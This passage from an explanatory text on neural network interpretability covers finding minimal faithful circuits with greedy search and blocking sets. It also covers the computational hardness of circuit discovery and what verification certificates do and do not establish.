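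If the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, one greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit. This is because a component that the search can't remove from one circuit also can't be removed from the smaller circuits it reaches later. The XOR network violates this condition, because v₁ alone is faithful but adding v₂ makes the circuit unfaithful.

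Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotonic if it requires both kinds of robustness and the patching region includes the input region. They also assume that every combination of individually reachable activations is reachable. This is a strong assumption, since units that depend on the same input generally can't take all combinations of their separate values.

To find the smallest faithful circuit of all, they use blocking sets, which are groups of components whose joint removal makes every circuit unfaithful. A faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. If the test is monotonic, the smallest set of components that meets this condition is a smallest faithful circuit. The AND network has two blocking sets, {a} and {b}, so the circuit needs both edges. In the OR network, the smallest blocking set is {a, b}, so one edge is enough. Removing single edges can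 reveal only blocking sets of size one, so it finds none in the OR network.

The search checks groups of one component, then two, then three. For 100 components there are 166,750 groups of up to three, and larger groups quickly become too many to check. Even an incomplete list of groups gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. In the experiments, some greedy circuits matched this limit, which proves they were as small as possible.

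#### Hardness, and what a certificate covers

These methods need a lot of computation partly because the problem itself is hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) analyse many versions of circuit discovery in simple layered networks. These include finding local circuits, which need to work for only one given input, and global circuits, which need to work for all inputs. They prove that many versions are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. Others are Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which probably makes them harder still. Limiting the network's depth doesn't remove the difficulty, and several of the problems are also hard to approximate.

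Quasi-minimal circuits are a tractable exception, and the binary search above comes from the same paper. The hardness results rule out a fast method that always finds the smallest circuit, unless P = NP. They are worst-case results, so they don't show that finding a small circuit in a typical trained network is hard.

Scale is the more immediate obstacle for language models. Verifiers can handle moderately large image networks, but Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that transformers remain a major challenge.

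Verification also certifies the chosen circuit, not a ranking of its components. The greedy search tests components in some order, and the proof is valid whatever the order. In the OR network, a verifier would certify whichever edge the search left. The search could use a gradient score or a flow-like share to try removing the least promising components first. The certificate would then apply to the resulting circuit, but it wouldn't show that a component with a high score matters more than one with a low score.
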